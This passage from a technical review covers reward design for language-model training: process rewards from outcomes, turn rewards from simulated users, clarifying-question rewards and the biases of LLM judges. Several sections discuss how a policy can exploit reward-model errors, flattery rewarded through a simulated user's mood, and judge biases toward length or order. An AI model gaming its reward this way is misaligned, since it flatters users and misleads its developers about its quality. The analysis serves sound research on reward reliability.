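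It also assumes that the data cover what the new policy will do. Suppose a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of ten steps. It is then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely to produce the complete solution made of those steps. The ratio for a single step in a given situation can be much smaller, because many solutions may pass through that situation. Jia and colleagues prove that the smaller ratio is enough for learning from outcomes, as it is for learning from step rewards. Researchers had expected learning from outcomes to depend on the larger one.

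This result helps less with text than with a board game, where different moves can lead to the same position. A language model's situation is everything written so far, so two solutions that differ in one early word can never reach the same situation afterward. By the last step, the two ratios are equal unless the analysis treats different wordings as the same situation. Step rewards have the same coverage problem, so the comparison between the two kinds of data still holds, but the guarantee may require an impractical amount of either kind.

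Jia and colleagues also examine how to turn success rates into step rewards. Suppose the policy starts with a 0.50 chance of solving a problem. Its first step raises the chance to 0.75, its second lowers it to 0.25, and its third gives the right answer, which raises it to 1. Rewarding each step by the change in this chance gives +0.25, −0.50 and +0.75, for a total of 0.50. The total always equals the final outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the starting chance, so every right solution to this problem totals 0.50 and every wrong one −0.50, however many steps it has.

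Rewarding each step with its success rate would give 0.75, 0.25 and 1, and a policy could collect more reward by adding steps that leave its chance of success unchanged. Jia and colleagues prove that the changes in success rate, called *advantages*, can serve as an optimal process reward, whichever policy finishes the solutions, while the rates themselves can lead to a worse policy. Math-Shepherd's rewards resemble the rates. Even advantages are safe only if the success rates are accurate, and a policy can still exploit a learned PRM's errors.

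Step labels may still be worth collecting in practice, since they can reduce the data needed and expose right answers reached by wrong reasoning.

### Learning to check steps by predicting outcomes

The implicit PRMs learned from outcomes but were poor at finding errors. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) got much better results by having the reward model write out its reasoning. Its method, TIPS, gives a language model a problem and a proposed solution. The model writes an analysis, labels each step, and predicts whether the solution is correct. It receives a reward of 1 if the prediction is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels. GRPO then reinforces the whole response, including the analysis and the step labels.

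The idea is that checking the steps helps the model predict the outcome, so training should favour responses that check them well. Training on only 3,200 solutions labelled right or wrong raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2. Zhang and colleagues' best PRM, with 72 billion parameters, scored 78.3, and OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 without special training for the task. An implicit PRM that Fan and colleagues trained on 197,000 solutions scored 41.5.

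The written analysis seems essential. A version of TIPS without it gained 0.7 points on ProcessBench in one pass through the data, compared with 13.9 for the full method. Although the 4-billion-parameter model got better at finding errors, its accuracy when choosing among eight solutions rose only from 72.8% to 73.3%.

Fan and colleagues support the idea with a lower bound on how much the analysis must reveal about the steps, measured in bits:

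$$\text{step information} \;\geq\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

H(D | R) is the model's uncertainty about the outcome before it writes anything. H_b(P_e) is the uncertainty that corresponds to its final error rate, P_e. The last term is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the model knew which steps were correct. Suppose the outcome starts as a coin toss (1 bit of uncertainty) and the model ends with a 10% error rate (0.47 bits). If the steps fully determine the outcome, the last term is zero, and the analysis must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps.

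This is a weak guarantee, because the analysis could satisfy it by establishing that a mistake exists without locating it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct seems to have learned something like this, since it quickly became better at predicting outcomes, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell.

The bound also gets weaker when steps don't determine the outcome. Fan and colleagues tested TIPS on tasks in which a model searches for information or uses software tools. After training, the 4-billion-parameter model found the first error 49.1% of the time, up from 43.7%, a much smaller gain than in maths. They attribute the smaller gain partly to failures of omission, such as not gathering enough evidence, in which no step is clearly wrong. A reply to the woman who has fallen out with her sister could fail in the same way if it leaves out a question about what caused the quarrel.

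### When there is no answer to check

Nearly all of these methods depend on a final answer that a rule can check. Math-Shepherd checks the answer at the end of every continuation, VeriGate uses the check to determine when to apply its PRM, and TIPS uses the check to reward predictions. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) notes that PRIME works only for tasks with a binary outcome.

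A developer could ask a model to finish the advice to the woman in eight ways, but no program could count how many endings were right. A learned reward model could score them instead. The label for each sentence would then predict the reward model's score, including any bias toward long or agreeable replies.

Step rewards could also be derived from comparisons between whole answers. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* derives its implicit step rewards from pairs of attempts, so in principle it requires only a judgement of which attempt was better. Jia and colleagues also extend their proof to such comparisons, under the Bradley-Terry model. Either method could turn a preference between two conversations into rewards for their parts, but those rewards would carry the annotators' biases.

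The main exception is labelling by a language model that judges each step, which doesn't require a known answer. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes related methods in which a model evaluates its own reasoning or combines verdicts from several prompts. Developers could apply these methods to conversation today, but the rewards would be only as good as the model's judgement of each sentence.

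## Can single turns of a conversation be rewarded?

A *turn*, one reply from the assistant, is the closest thing in a conversation to a proof step. Turns are easier to separate than steps of reasoning, but few of them are right or wrong in themselves. For example, when a woman wants advice after falling out with her sister, the assistant might ask what the argument was about. The question can improve the later advice if she answers, but it only annoys her if she has already explained. The reward for a turn therefore has to depend on the earlier conversation and on what the user does next.

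### One score for three turns

The simplest alternative is to score the finished conversation and give every turn the same credit. Suppose a developer could measure how well a user is doing on a scale from 0 to 1. The user starts at 0.2 and is at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7 after each of the assistant's three replies, so the replies changed the score by +0.3, −0.2 and +0.4. If 0.7 is one standard deviation above the average for conversations with the same starting point, GRPO gives all three replies an advantage of +1. It reinforces the second reply, which left the user worse off, as strongly as the other two.

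Such errors average out over many conversations, because harmful replies turn up more often in conversations that end badly, but this can take a lot of conversations. Suppose each of eight turns shifts the final score by an independent amount of the same typical size. Each turn then accounts for an eighth of the variance in the final score, so estimating its effect from final scores takes roughly eight times as many conversations as measuring the change at that turn.

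### Tracking a simulated user's state

A language model playing the user can report a number after each reply, which real users don't do. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) used such a simulator in *EIBench* to train models for emotional conversations. Their 2,222 scenarios cover comforting a distressed user (support), keeping a boundary under pressure (defence), regaining trust after the model's own mistake (repair) and building rapport with a stranger (charm).

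After each reply, the simulator writes the user's next message and updates two numbers between 0 and 100. One, a, measures negative emotion, and the other, t, measures the user's trust and willingness to engage. The reward for a turn is

$$r_{\text{turn}} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{-\Delta a}{100} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\Delta t}{100}$$

where Δ means the change since the previous turn. A reply that lowers anger from 75 to 65 and raises trust from 20 to 26 earns 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08.

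The whole conversation also gets a final reward. It is 0 if the user ends where she started, +1 if she reaches a state that counts as success in that scenario, and −1 if she reaches one that counts as failure. Zhu and colleagues combine the two rewards as

$$A_{\text{turn}} = A_{\text{final}} + \alpha\,(r_{\text{turn}} - \bar{r})$$

Here A_final is the ordinary GRPO advantage for the conversation, r̄ is the average turn reward within it, and α sets the weight of the turn rewards. In the earlier example the average change is 0.167, so with α = 5 the three replies get advantages of about 1.7, −0.8 and 2.2. They still average +1. Subtracting r̄ moves credit between turns without changing the total for the conversation. (Zhu and colleagues set α to 15, because turn rewards in their simulations usually differed from the average by only about 0.01.)

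The table gives the scores of an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, on new scenarios, where 100 means full success and −100 full failure.

| Training | Charm | Defence | Repair | Support | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | +14.6 | −21.4 | −35.9 | −43.3 | −22.4 |
| final reward only | +22.6 | −16.0 | −14.1 | −6.2 | −4.9 |
| turn rewards added, average not subtracted | +14.2 | −2.0 | +7.8 | +23.6 | +10.0 |
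| full method without the floor | +37.2 | −11.1 | +10.1 | +30.2 | +14.4 |
| full method | +37.8 | +0.2 | +15.6 | +43.5 | +22.4 |

The final reward alone helped, but turn rewards produced most of the gain. The *floor* is a minimum of 0.1 for the standard deviation in GRPO's formula, which stops tiny differences between conversations from producing large advantages. With the full method, a 32-billion-parameter model reached +28.7, higher than all 15 off-the-shelf models in the comparison. The best of those, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored +23.0. Training lowered the two models' scores on a mathematics competition by two to four points.

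This kind of reward credits the turn at which the user's state changed, which may not be the turn that caused the change. In the example, the second reply might have told the woman that she had been unfair to her sister. She might have felt worse at first, and the third reply might have helped only because she had accepted the point. The formula would discourage the honest reply and credit the one after it. A better reward would measure how much each turn changed the *expected final* state, much like the changes in success rate that Jia and colleagues recommend for maths, but this requires estimating how the conversation will continue.

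### Sampling the rest of the conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, make this estimate by simulation. The model and a simulated user continue the conversation from a candidate reply, and the reward is the average score of the resulting conversations:

$$\text{reward}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{future}}\big[R^*(\text{history} + m + \text{future} \mid g)\big]$$

Here m is the reply and g is the user's goal. The score R* is the sum of how well the end result meets the goal and a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. A clarifying question earns credit if it tends to produce a better result later.

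Simulating how a conversation might continue takes a lot of computation. Suppose a developer compares eight replies at each of five turns and continues each reply three times for two more exchanges. Rewarding that one conversation takes 240 simulated exchanges. To limit the computation, Wu and colleagues looked only one to three turns ahead. On a document-editing task, this still worked better than scoring the immediate reply, and looking further ahead generally helped.

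Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to help simulated users with documents, code and maths, and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. One trained version raised maths accuracy from 12.5% to 16.5% and the share of programs that passed their tests from 11.0% to 13.0%. For documents, a measure of word overlap with the target article rose only from 35.0 to 36.8, while a judge's rating of interactivity rose from 62 to 92. In their study of 201 people writing documents with an assistant, the trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4%.

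### Counting what a question brings out

A developer can measure the progress made by clarifying questions more concretely, by counting the missing facts that each one recovers. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) starts with 4,930 detailed requests to a commercial assistant. Language models list the goals and details in each request, then remove some to produce vague versions. A request for a laptop recommendation might lose the budget and the intended use. A simulated user has the full request but reveals a detail only when the model asks about it.

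A question that recovers n new facts earns

$$R_{\text{turn}} = \alpha \min(n, n_{\max}) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(F_1^{(k)} - \lambda L_k\right)$$

The first term rewards the facts recovered immediately, up to a cap. The second averages the value of K possible continuations. Here F₁ measures how well the final answer covers what the user wanted, L is the number of turns, and λ is the penalty per turn.

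With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, a question about the laptop's budget and use recovers two facts. If its continuations are worth 0.7 on average, its reward is 0.7 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.9. A question about colour recovers one fact, and if its continuations are worth 0.5 on average, its reward is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. A question that recovers nothing gets the average continuation value of the alternatives minus the turn penalty, which is 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55.

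Zhang and colleagues avoided running a simulator during training by mapping possible conversations in advance, with a stronger model proposing the questions. Conversations that have recovered the same facts share a point on this map, even if their wording differs. The researchers can therefore reuse the same estimates for many conversations, unlike with written maths solutions. But the map ignores differences in tone and in how much patience the user has left.

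The seven models that Zhang and colleagues tested each asked a question in response to at most 11% of vague requests. Training raised the rate for Qwen3.5-27B from about 2% to 88–91%. A prompt encouraging questions raised it only to 38–47%, and also made the model ask questions about 43% of requests that were already complete, compared with 5% for the trained model. For the vaguest requests, training raised the coverage score of the model's answers from 0.38 to 0.67. Without the continuation term, coverage was 0.06 to 0.07 lower, though the model recovered nearly as many facts per question.

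Zhang and colleagues say these gains are probably an upper bound because their simulated user cooperates. Real people may answer only part of a question, change the subject or refuse to elaborate. Their preferences may also emerge during the conversation, while the benchmark fixes them in advance.

### Scoring the reasoning behind a reply

*PEER* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) rewards emotional support without simulating the user's response during training. Before each reply, the model writes three reasoning steps in which it identifies the user's problem, infers their emotional state and chooses a strategy. A single reward model marks each step true or false and then compares the reply with a reference. The team used one reward model because separate ones could contradict each other. For example, one might approve reasoning that calls for comfort while another prefers a reply full of practical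 advice.

Each true step earns 0.5 points, a reply at least as good as the reference earns 0.5, and a complete format earns 1. The reasoning can therefore earn three times as many points as the reply the user reads. The reward model was unreliable at finding faulty reasoning, even after training on labels from 20 annotators. On new examples, it detected 67% of false steps about the user's problem, 30% of those about her emotions and 43% of those about strategy. When choosing among four possible verdicts on the reply, it matched people's verdict 62% of the time.

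On SAGE, a test that tracks a simulated user's emotional state, the starting model scored 72.5. Imitating reference replies lowered the score to 26.0, and reinforcement learning with the reward model then raised it to 73.5. When the team also reduced the reward for replies that resembled earlier messages or other replies in the group, the score reached 85.1. Nearly all of the improvement over the starting model on this test came with this penalty for repetition. The contribution of the step scores is unclear because none of the trained versions used the reply reward alone.

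### Giving a conversation a checkable end

Some conversations can have a verifiable reward. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) split maths and programming problems into up to five pieces and revealed one per turn. Models often do badly in this setting because they guess before they have all the information and then fail to recover. In most training conversations all the pieces appeared, and the model received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. When some pieces were withheld, it received 1 for abstaining.

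The reward still comes only at the end, so it doesn't identify the turn that went wrong. Li and colleagues made learning easier by starting with complete problems. They added another piece only once the average reward reached 80% of its level on those problems. After training, Qwen3-8B kept 75.1% of its accuracy when problems arrived in pieces instead of all at once, up from 62.6%. Its rate of correct abstention rose from 33.5% to 73.4%.

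The share of unsolvable problems in training has to be chosen carefully, because abstaining is easier to learn than solving. Before training, the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, solved 44% of maths problems given in pieces. If half the training problems were unsolvable, a model with that accuracy would get an average reward of 0.22 by always answering and 0.50 by always abstaining. If only a tenth were unsolvable, it would get 0.40 by always answering and 0.10 by always abstaining. Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they raised the unsolvable share from 10% to 50%. The model's correct abstentions rose from 68.4% to 92.8%, but the accuracy it kept fell from 71.9% to 27.4%.

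Li and colleagues trained only on maths and code problems, which are either solvable or not. Requests for personal advice are rarely so clear-cut. An assistant can say something useful to the woman before it knows everything about the quarrel, and no rule can determine when it knows enough.

### How realistic are simulated users?

Several of these methods depend on a language model playing the user, and such models are easier to deal with than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* tested this in customer service.

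This 2026 paper reports that simulated customers volunteered information, stayed polite and put up with the agent's errors. Agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and up to 77.8% with simulators. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users in coding and writing and also found a large gap.

A language model's rating may not reveal this gap. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a judge gave simulated users an average quality score of 0.851 and a human reference set 0.772. *ToolTurns* attributes the difference largely to the simulated conversations being longer and more elaborate, and doesn't claim that the simulators were more human.

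The most direct test of a simulator is whether training against it helps real people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, 2026) trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant against different simulators, with judges scoring each whole conversation. They then had 283 people compare the results. The assistant trained against a role-playing model earned higher rewards during training, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time, no detectable gain. When the simulator had learned from real users' messages, people preferred the trained assistant 58.1% of the time.

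On a benchmark of real requests, the simulator trained on real messages had its largest advantage, 12.9 percentage points, in creative writing. The choice of simulator made no significant difference for maths and coding. Using a larger role-playing model didn't help. Suh and colleagues suggest that role-playing models respond too predictably, whereas people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated.

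Wu and colleagues found that a model trained with a role-playing simulator did benefit real people. Their participants had a specific document to write, and the training reward compared each result with an existing article, so the simulator's realism may have mattered less. Realism probably matters more for turn rewards based on mood, because the simulator also supplies the score.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) defends simulators as an effective, low-cost substitute for people in evaluation, especially when the simulators draw on varied user profiles. Zhu and colleagues found that their simulator ranked the off-the-shelf models much as people did in more than 4,000 comparisons, with a rank correlation of 0.82 (1 would be perfect agreement). They acknowledge that the turn scores are noisy but argue that the noise doesn't change the overall ranking. Training is a harder test because it pushes a model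 toward replies that the simulator overrates, and the human comparisons didn't include the trained models.

The 8-billion-parameter model scored +22.4 with the simulator it was trained against and +16.6 with a second one, so most of the gain carried over. The score fell most in the support and charm scenes, perhaps because the two simulators rate warmth differently.

Better simulators are possible. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small model to predict the next message in everyday conversations. In blind comparisons with the real message, annotators chose the untrained model's version 36.5% of the time. Training on real messages raised this to 47.25%, and letting the model reason first raised it to 49.75%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Versions trained on a judge's score never won, even though the judge compared their output with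 the real message.

### Does rewarding mood encourage flattery?

OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings suggests that immediate approval is a risky target, and a simulated user's mood is a similar target. Rewarding changes in mood offers some protection, because a compliment that raises the user's mood by 0.2 adds nothing to the total if the effect wears off a turn later. But the simulated conversations in *EIBench* training last at most eight turns. If the user still feels flattered at the end, the final reward is high too, and the simulation stops before later consequences, such as her sending her sister an angry letter, can affect it.

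The defence scenes are the nearest evidence, because the model has to refuse something while the user presses it to give in. All 15 off-the-shelf models left the simulated user worse off than at the start. The score measures only her emotion and trust, not whether the model kept its boundary, so giving in could raise the score if it pleased her. Training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score in these scenes only from −21.4 to +0.2. If giving in were an easy way to score highly, the model would probably have learned to do it, and its score would have risen more. Still, we can't tell from the score alone whether the model stood firm, and these scenes don't test unprompted praise or agreement with a user's mistaken view of a quarrel.

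### Where turn rewards fit

Turn rewards are most promising when progress can be checked without relying on the user's mood. An assistant gathering requirements for a program could earn a reward for uncovering a missing one. In troubleshooting, the checks are whether a question rules out possible causes and whether the device eventually works. A tutor's hint could earn a reward if the student then solves a new problem, though a simulated student would have to make the kinds of mistakes real students make.

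Comforting someone, writing a story together and advising a woman on a quarrel with her sister are harder to reward this way, because the simulator has to supply the user's taste as well as the facts. A developer could still reward part of such a conversation. For example, a program can count it as progress when the assistant finds out what the sisters argued about and whether the woman wants to reconcile, but the quality of its advice remains a matter of judgement.

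## How far can a language model's judgement be trusted?

A developer can delegate that judgement to another language model, called an *LLM judge*, which is prompted or fine-tuned to grade or compare answers. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists providing training rewards, comparing models and filtering data among the uses of LLM judges.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named the method and first tested it systematically. In *single-answer grading*, the prompt contains the user's message, one reply and an instruction such as "rate this reply from 1 to 10". In *pairwise comparison*, it contains two replies, and the judge picks the better one or declares a tie. Either prompt can also include a *reference answer*, a reply that the developer already considers good.

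Comparisons can pick up differences too small to change a grade, but they need more calls to the judge. A GRPO group of eight answers contains 28 pairs, so comparing every pair in both orders takes 56 calls, while grading each answer separately takes eight.

*Magis-Bench* (2026) used four leading models to grade answers to 74 questions from Brazilian judicial examinations. Grading one model's answers cost $4.43 to $5.91 per grader, or six to eight cents per answer. At that price, grading the 76,800 answers in the small training run would cost about $4,600 to $6,100, less than the lowest estimate for human scoring. A smaller grader and shorter answers would reduce the cost.

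### From a verdict to a number

A judge samples its grade like any other text, so the same reply may get a 7 in one run and an 8 in the next. Instead of using the sampled grade, a developer can look up the probability that the judge gives to each possible grade k and take the weighted average:

$$\text{score} = \sum_k k \cdot P(k)$$

Suppose the judge gives one reply a 20% chance of a 6, 50% of a 7 and 30% of an 8, and gives another reply chances of 10%, 50% and 40% for the same grades. The average grades are 7.1 and 7.3. The most likely grade is 7 for both, so using it would hide the difference. Sampling one grade for each reply would produce a tie 39% of the time and put the reply with the lower average first 23% of the time.

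The developer can't compute the average for some commercial models, because their probabilities aren't available. If the judge writes out its reasoning first, the probabilities also depend on that reasoning, which can vary between runs, so the developer may still need several samples.

### Is agreeing with people enough?

Zheng and colleagues had six models answer 80 two-turn questions, a set they called MT-bench. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers. On the first turn, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time, while two humans agreed 81% of the time. These figures leave out ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers, which made up 36% of the comparisons between GPT-4 and humans. With them included, GPT-4 agreed with a human 66% of the time and two humans agreed 63% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

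Matching human agreement is a weak standard for a reward, partly because many of the comparisons were easy. The six models compared ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with humans nearly 100% of the time on the most unequal pairs of models but about 70% of the time on closely matched ones. Reinforcement learning compares answers from a single policy, so the 70% figure is probably the better guide.

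A judge can also agree with people more often than they agree with each other and still make systematic mistakes. Suppose that on every question, 90% of people prefer the same answer. Two random people then agree 82% of the time, and a judge that always sides with the majority agrees with a random person 90% of the time. A judge with 85% agreement therefore contradicts the majority on about 6% of questions. If the worse answer is longer or more flattering in all of those cases, a policy can learn to exploit them.

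A judge's overall agreement rate doesn't show whether its errors consistently favour or penalise a particular model. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge with 85% agreement could overrate or underrate a model by up to 15 percentage points. In the worst case, it could reverse the ranking of two models that differ by almost 30 points.

### Order, length and familiar answers

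When a language model compares two answers, their order can change its verdict. Zheng and colleagues tested this with pairs of similar answers from GPT-3.5. As judges, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude-v1 for 24%. When a verdict changed, the judge had usually favoured the answer shown first.

The usual correction is to ask the judge in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts match. This removes the advantage of coming first, but it doubles the cost and would have turned 35% of GPT-4's verdicts on these pairs into ties. Adding three examples of good judgements to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5% but made each call four times as expensive. Averaging the judge's probabilities across the two orders loses less information than counting mismatched verdicts as ties. If the judge gives answer A an 80% chance of being better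 when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, the average is 65%.

These judges are old, but *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) still lists order effects among the systematic errors of LLM judges. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decisions, tried one frontier model as a judge and reports that it behaved as the earlier literature describes.

To test for a bias towards length, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and added a reworded copy of each item. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2 correct for length by estimating what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. That works for an average over many prompts, but training relies on scores for individual replies, and the correction doesn't show whether a particular long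 reply deserved its score.

Judges may also favour their own answers. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. However, both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. Zheng and colleagues considered the data too limited to draw a conclusion.

Developers can reduce this risk by using a judge from another company or combining several judges. In *Magis-Bench*, four judges from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic ranked 23 models almost identically, with an agreement score of 0.984 out of 1, so any bias towards a judge's own company had little effect on the ranking. But the judges were given official marking criteria, which may have limited the influence of their own preferences, and a bias shared by all four wouldn't have lowered their agreement.

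A judge's bias toward one model's style matters less in GRPO than on a leaderboard, because all answers in a group come from the same policy and a bonus that applies equally to all of them cancels out. The bias affects training only when some answers in a group resemble the judge's own more than others do.

### Judging what it cannot solve

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested whether judges can tell right answers from wrong ones when style offers few clues. They had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times, kept the questions it got right at least once and wrong at least once, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. The 350 pairs cover general knowledge, reasoning, maths and programming. A judge saw each pair in both orders and got no credit if its verdicts contradicted each other. Guessing independently each time would therefore score 25%, and guessing once and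 choosing the same answer in both orders would score 50%.

GPT-4o scored 56.6%, DeepSeek-R1 73.1% and o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, 80.9%. Tan and colleagues also had four of the models solve the problems themselves. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved and the percentage of pairs it judged correctly.

| Model | All: solved | All: judged | Programming: solved | Programming: judged |
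|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 56.6 | 73.8 | 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6 | 64.3 | 88.1 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7 | 56.9 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3 | 47.1 | 64.3 | 26.2 |

Overall, the models judged answers about as well as they solved problems. They were worse at judging programs than at writing them, though being right whichever answer came first is a stricter test than solving a problem once. In maths, all four were better at judging than at solving. Newer models solve far more problems of this kind, so they probably judge these pairs better too, but the link between solving and judging suggests that they will struggle to judge answers to problems at the edge of their own ability.

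Language models are especially bad at spotting their own mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 64.3% accurate when judging pairs of answers written by GPT-4o, but only 44.8% accurate on pairs it had written itself. GPT-4o scored 53.9% on the pairs written by Claude. This is a problem for developers who want a model to judge its own answers during training.

A language model sometimes misjudges answers to a problem it can solve, because a wrong answer in the prompt misleads it. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing it each pair in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials. When the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, it failed in six trials, often by repeating a mistake from the answers it was judging. When it first solved the problem without seeing the answers and was then given its solution as a reference,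 it failed in three.

### Adding a reference answer

Open-ended requests don't have a single right answer, but a good example answer, or reference, may still help a model judge responses to them. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, tested this with 11 open models as judges. GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of the judges, wrote the references in most of the tests. The table shows the judges' average agreement with human verdicts across five datasets, and separately for two of them. The adversarial set contains pairs meant to mislead judges.

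| Prompt | All five | Adversarial | MT-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| basic, no reference | 72.3 | 61.7 | 74.6 |
| detailed instructions, no reference | 73.7 | 67.8 | 70.9 |
| reference with little guidance | 74.0 | 66.3 | 74.5 |
| reference with instructions for using it | 79.1 | 74.9 | 76.7 |

Most of the improvement depended on telling the judge how to use the reference, for example to check facts against it. The gain was smallest on MT-bench, the dataset closest to conversation. There, the detailed prompt that asked the judge to consider wordiness but gave no reference even lowered agreement with the human voters, perhaps because they liked longer answers.

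Weak judges gained the most from references. Llama-3-8B improved from 60.1% to 77.5%, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B improved only from 85.2% to 85.9%. A cheap judge with good references can therefore come close to an expensive one. The references also cost little, as DeepSeek-V3 wrote 60,000 for about $40. Shi and colleagues also report that human-edited references helped frontier judges on the adversarial set.

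Shi and colleagues then used these references to train two small models that judged their own answers. The team first trained each model to imitate the references, then had it compare five of its own answers to each prompt and trained it to prefer the best to the worst. On AlpacaEval 2, judging with references raised the final scores from 67.5 to 73.1 for the Llama model and from 65.1 to 70.0 for the Qwen model, about as high as with a separate reward model. GPT-4 Turbo judged this benchmark, so the scores may reflect preferences that language models share. References helped both models most in maths and coding, and helped the Qwen model less with creative tasks.

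A reference can mislead the judge when good answers differ. The prompt that worked best also tells the judge to discourage content that goes beyond the reference. If the reference advises the woman to write her sister a letter, a reply that suggests asking a cousin to pass on a message might lose marks for an idea that would have worked better.

### Why a judge cannot replace many human labels

Since judge models are cheap, developers would like to combine many of their verdicts with a few human ones. Suppose a judge marks 10,000 of a new model's replies as good or bad, and people mark 500 of the same replies. If the judge approves 82% of the 10,000, but people approve 8 percentage points more than the judge does on the 500, the corrected estimate of how often the replies are good is 90%. This removes the judge's average bias, but having only 500 human labels limits the precision of the correction.

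Dorner and colleagues prove a limit for every method of this kind that gives an unbiased estimate. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones. Even with unlimited free verdicts from the judge,

$$\frac{\text{human labels needed with the judge}}{\text{human labels needed without it}} \;\geq\; 1 - \rho^2$$

The main theorem of "Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier" bounds ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's marks and the human labels. It is at most 0.5 if the judge's marks are right at least half the time, but no more often than the judged model's replies are good. The judge can then save at most half of the human labels, which is no better than having twice as many labels and no judge.

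The table applies the formula to a judge that recognises 90% of good replies and 90% of bad ones. The last column shows the fewest human labels that, combined with the judge, could match the precision of 1,000 human labels alone.

| Replies that are good | Replies the judge approves | Share of the judge's rejections that are right | Human labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 360 |
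| 90% | 82% | 50% | 610 |
| 98% | 88% | 16% | 878 |

The judge is equally accurate in all three rows, but a better model writes fewer bad replies, so a larger share of the judge's rejections are mistakes. When the model and the judge make mistakes equally often, as in the second row, half of the rejections are right. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the number of labels needed by up to three quarters.

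The savings in labels were also small in practice. On MT-bench and MMLU, judges could replace fewer than half the labels except when a leading model judged a much weaker one. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped, but Llama 3.1 405B still couldn't replace half of them when it judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

The limit assumes that developers choose replies for human labelling at random and know nothing in advance about the judge's error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* builds such rates into its estimates. Knowing them reliably could save more labels, but they may change when the judge evaluates a new model. Judging can also be much easier than the task itself, in which case a judge may be more reliable than the model it judges.

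The theorem is about measuring a model's average quality, so it doesn't rule out training a strong policy with a weaker judge. Random errors in a reward can average out over many updates. But using the judge to check whether it still agrees with people can't save a developer much human labelling, and the savings shrink as the policy improves.

### Judging whole conversations

Most tests of judges use single replies, but conversations add other kinds of mistake, such as an assistant forgetting in the fifth turn what the user asked for in the first. A judge can also have trouble finding the right turn. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes lost track of an assistant's earlier reply when they split a conversation between two prompts, and that showing the whole conversation in one prompt largely prevented this.

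*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on pairs of conversations about documents in machine learning, biomedicine and finance. A language model writes both conversations and puts a flaw into one turn of one of them. The seven kinds of flaw include contradicting an earlier turn, forgetting an instruction and answering an ambiguous question without asking what the user meant. To get credit, a judge has to name the better conversation, the flawed turn and the kind of flaw. In a five-turn conversation, a random guess has a 1 in 70 chance of being right.

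The 21 judges' ratings, on a scale like the one used in chess, spanned nearly 1,200 points. On the usual version of that scale, the best judge's odds of getting a given pair right were almost 1,000 times the worst judge's. Weaker judges tended to give the same kind of flaw as their answer repeatedly. Rewriting the prompt for a middling judge didn't make it as good as the best judges of similar cost. Some open models beat leading commercial ones.

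Tang and colleagues removed the hardest pairs because a human check found labelling errors among them, so the benchmark may leave out some real but subtle flaws. Its conversations also come with a document that replies can be checked against. In *LRBench and Judge-R1*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that leading model judges struggle to spot subtle reasoning errors in long medical, legal and academic texts. Neither benchmark tests whether a judge can recognise good advice about a family quarrel.

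### Do better test scores mean better training?

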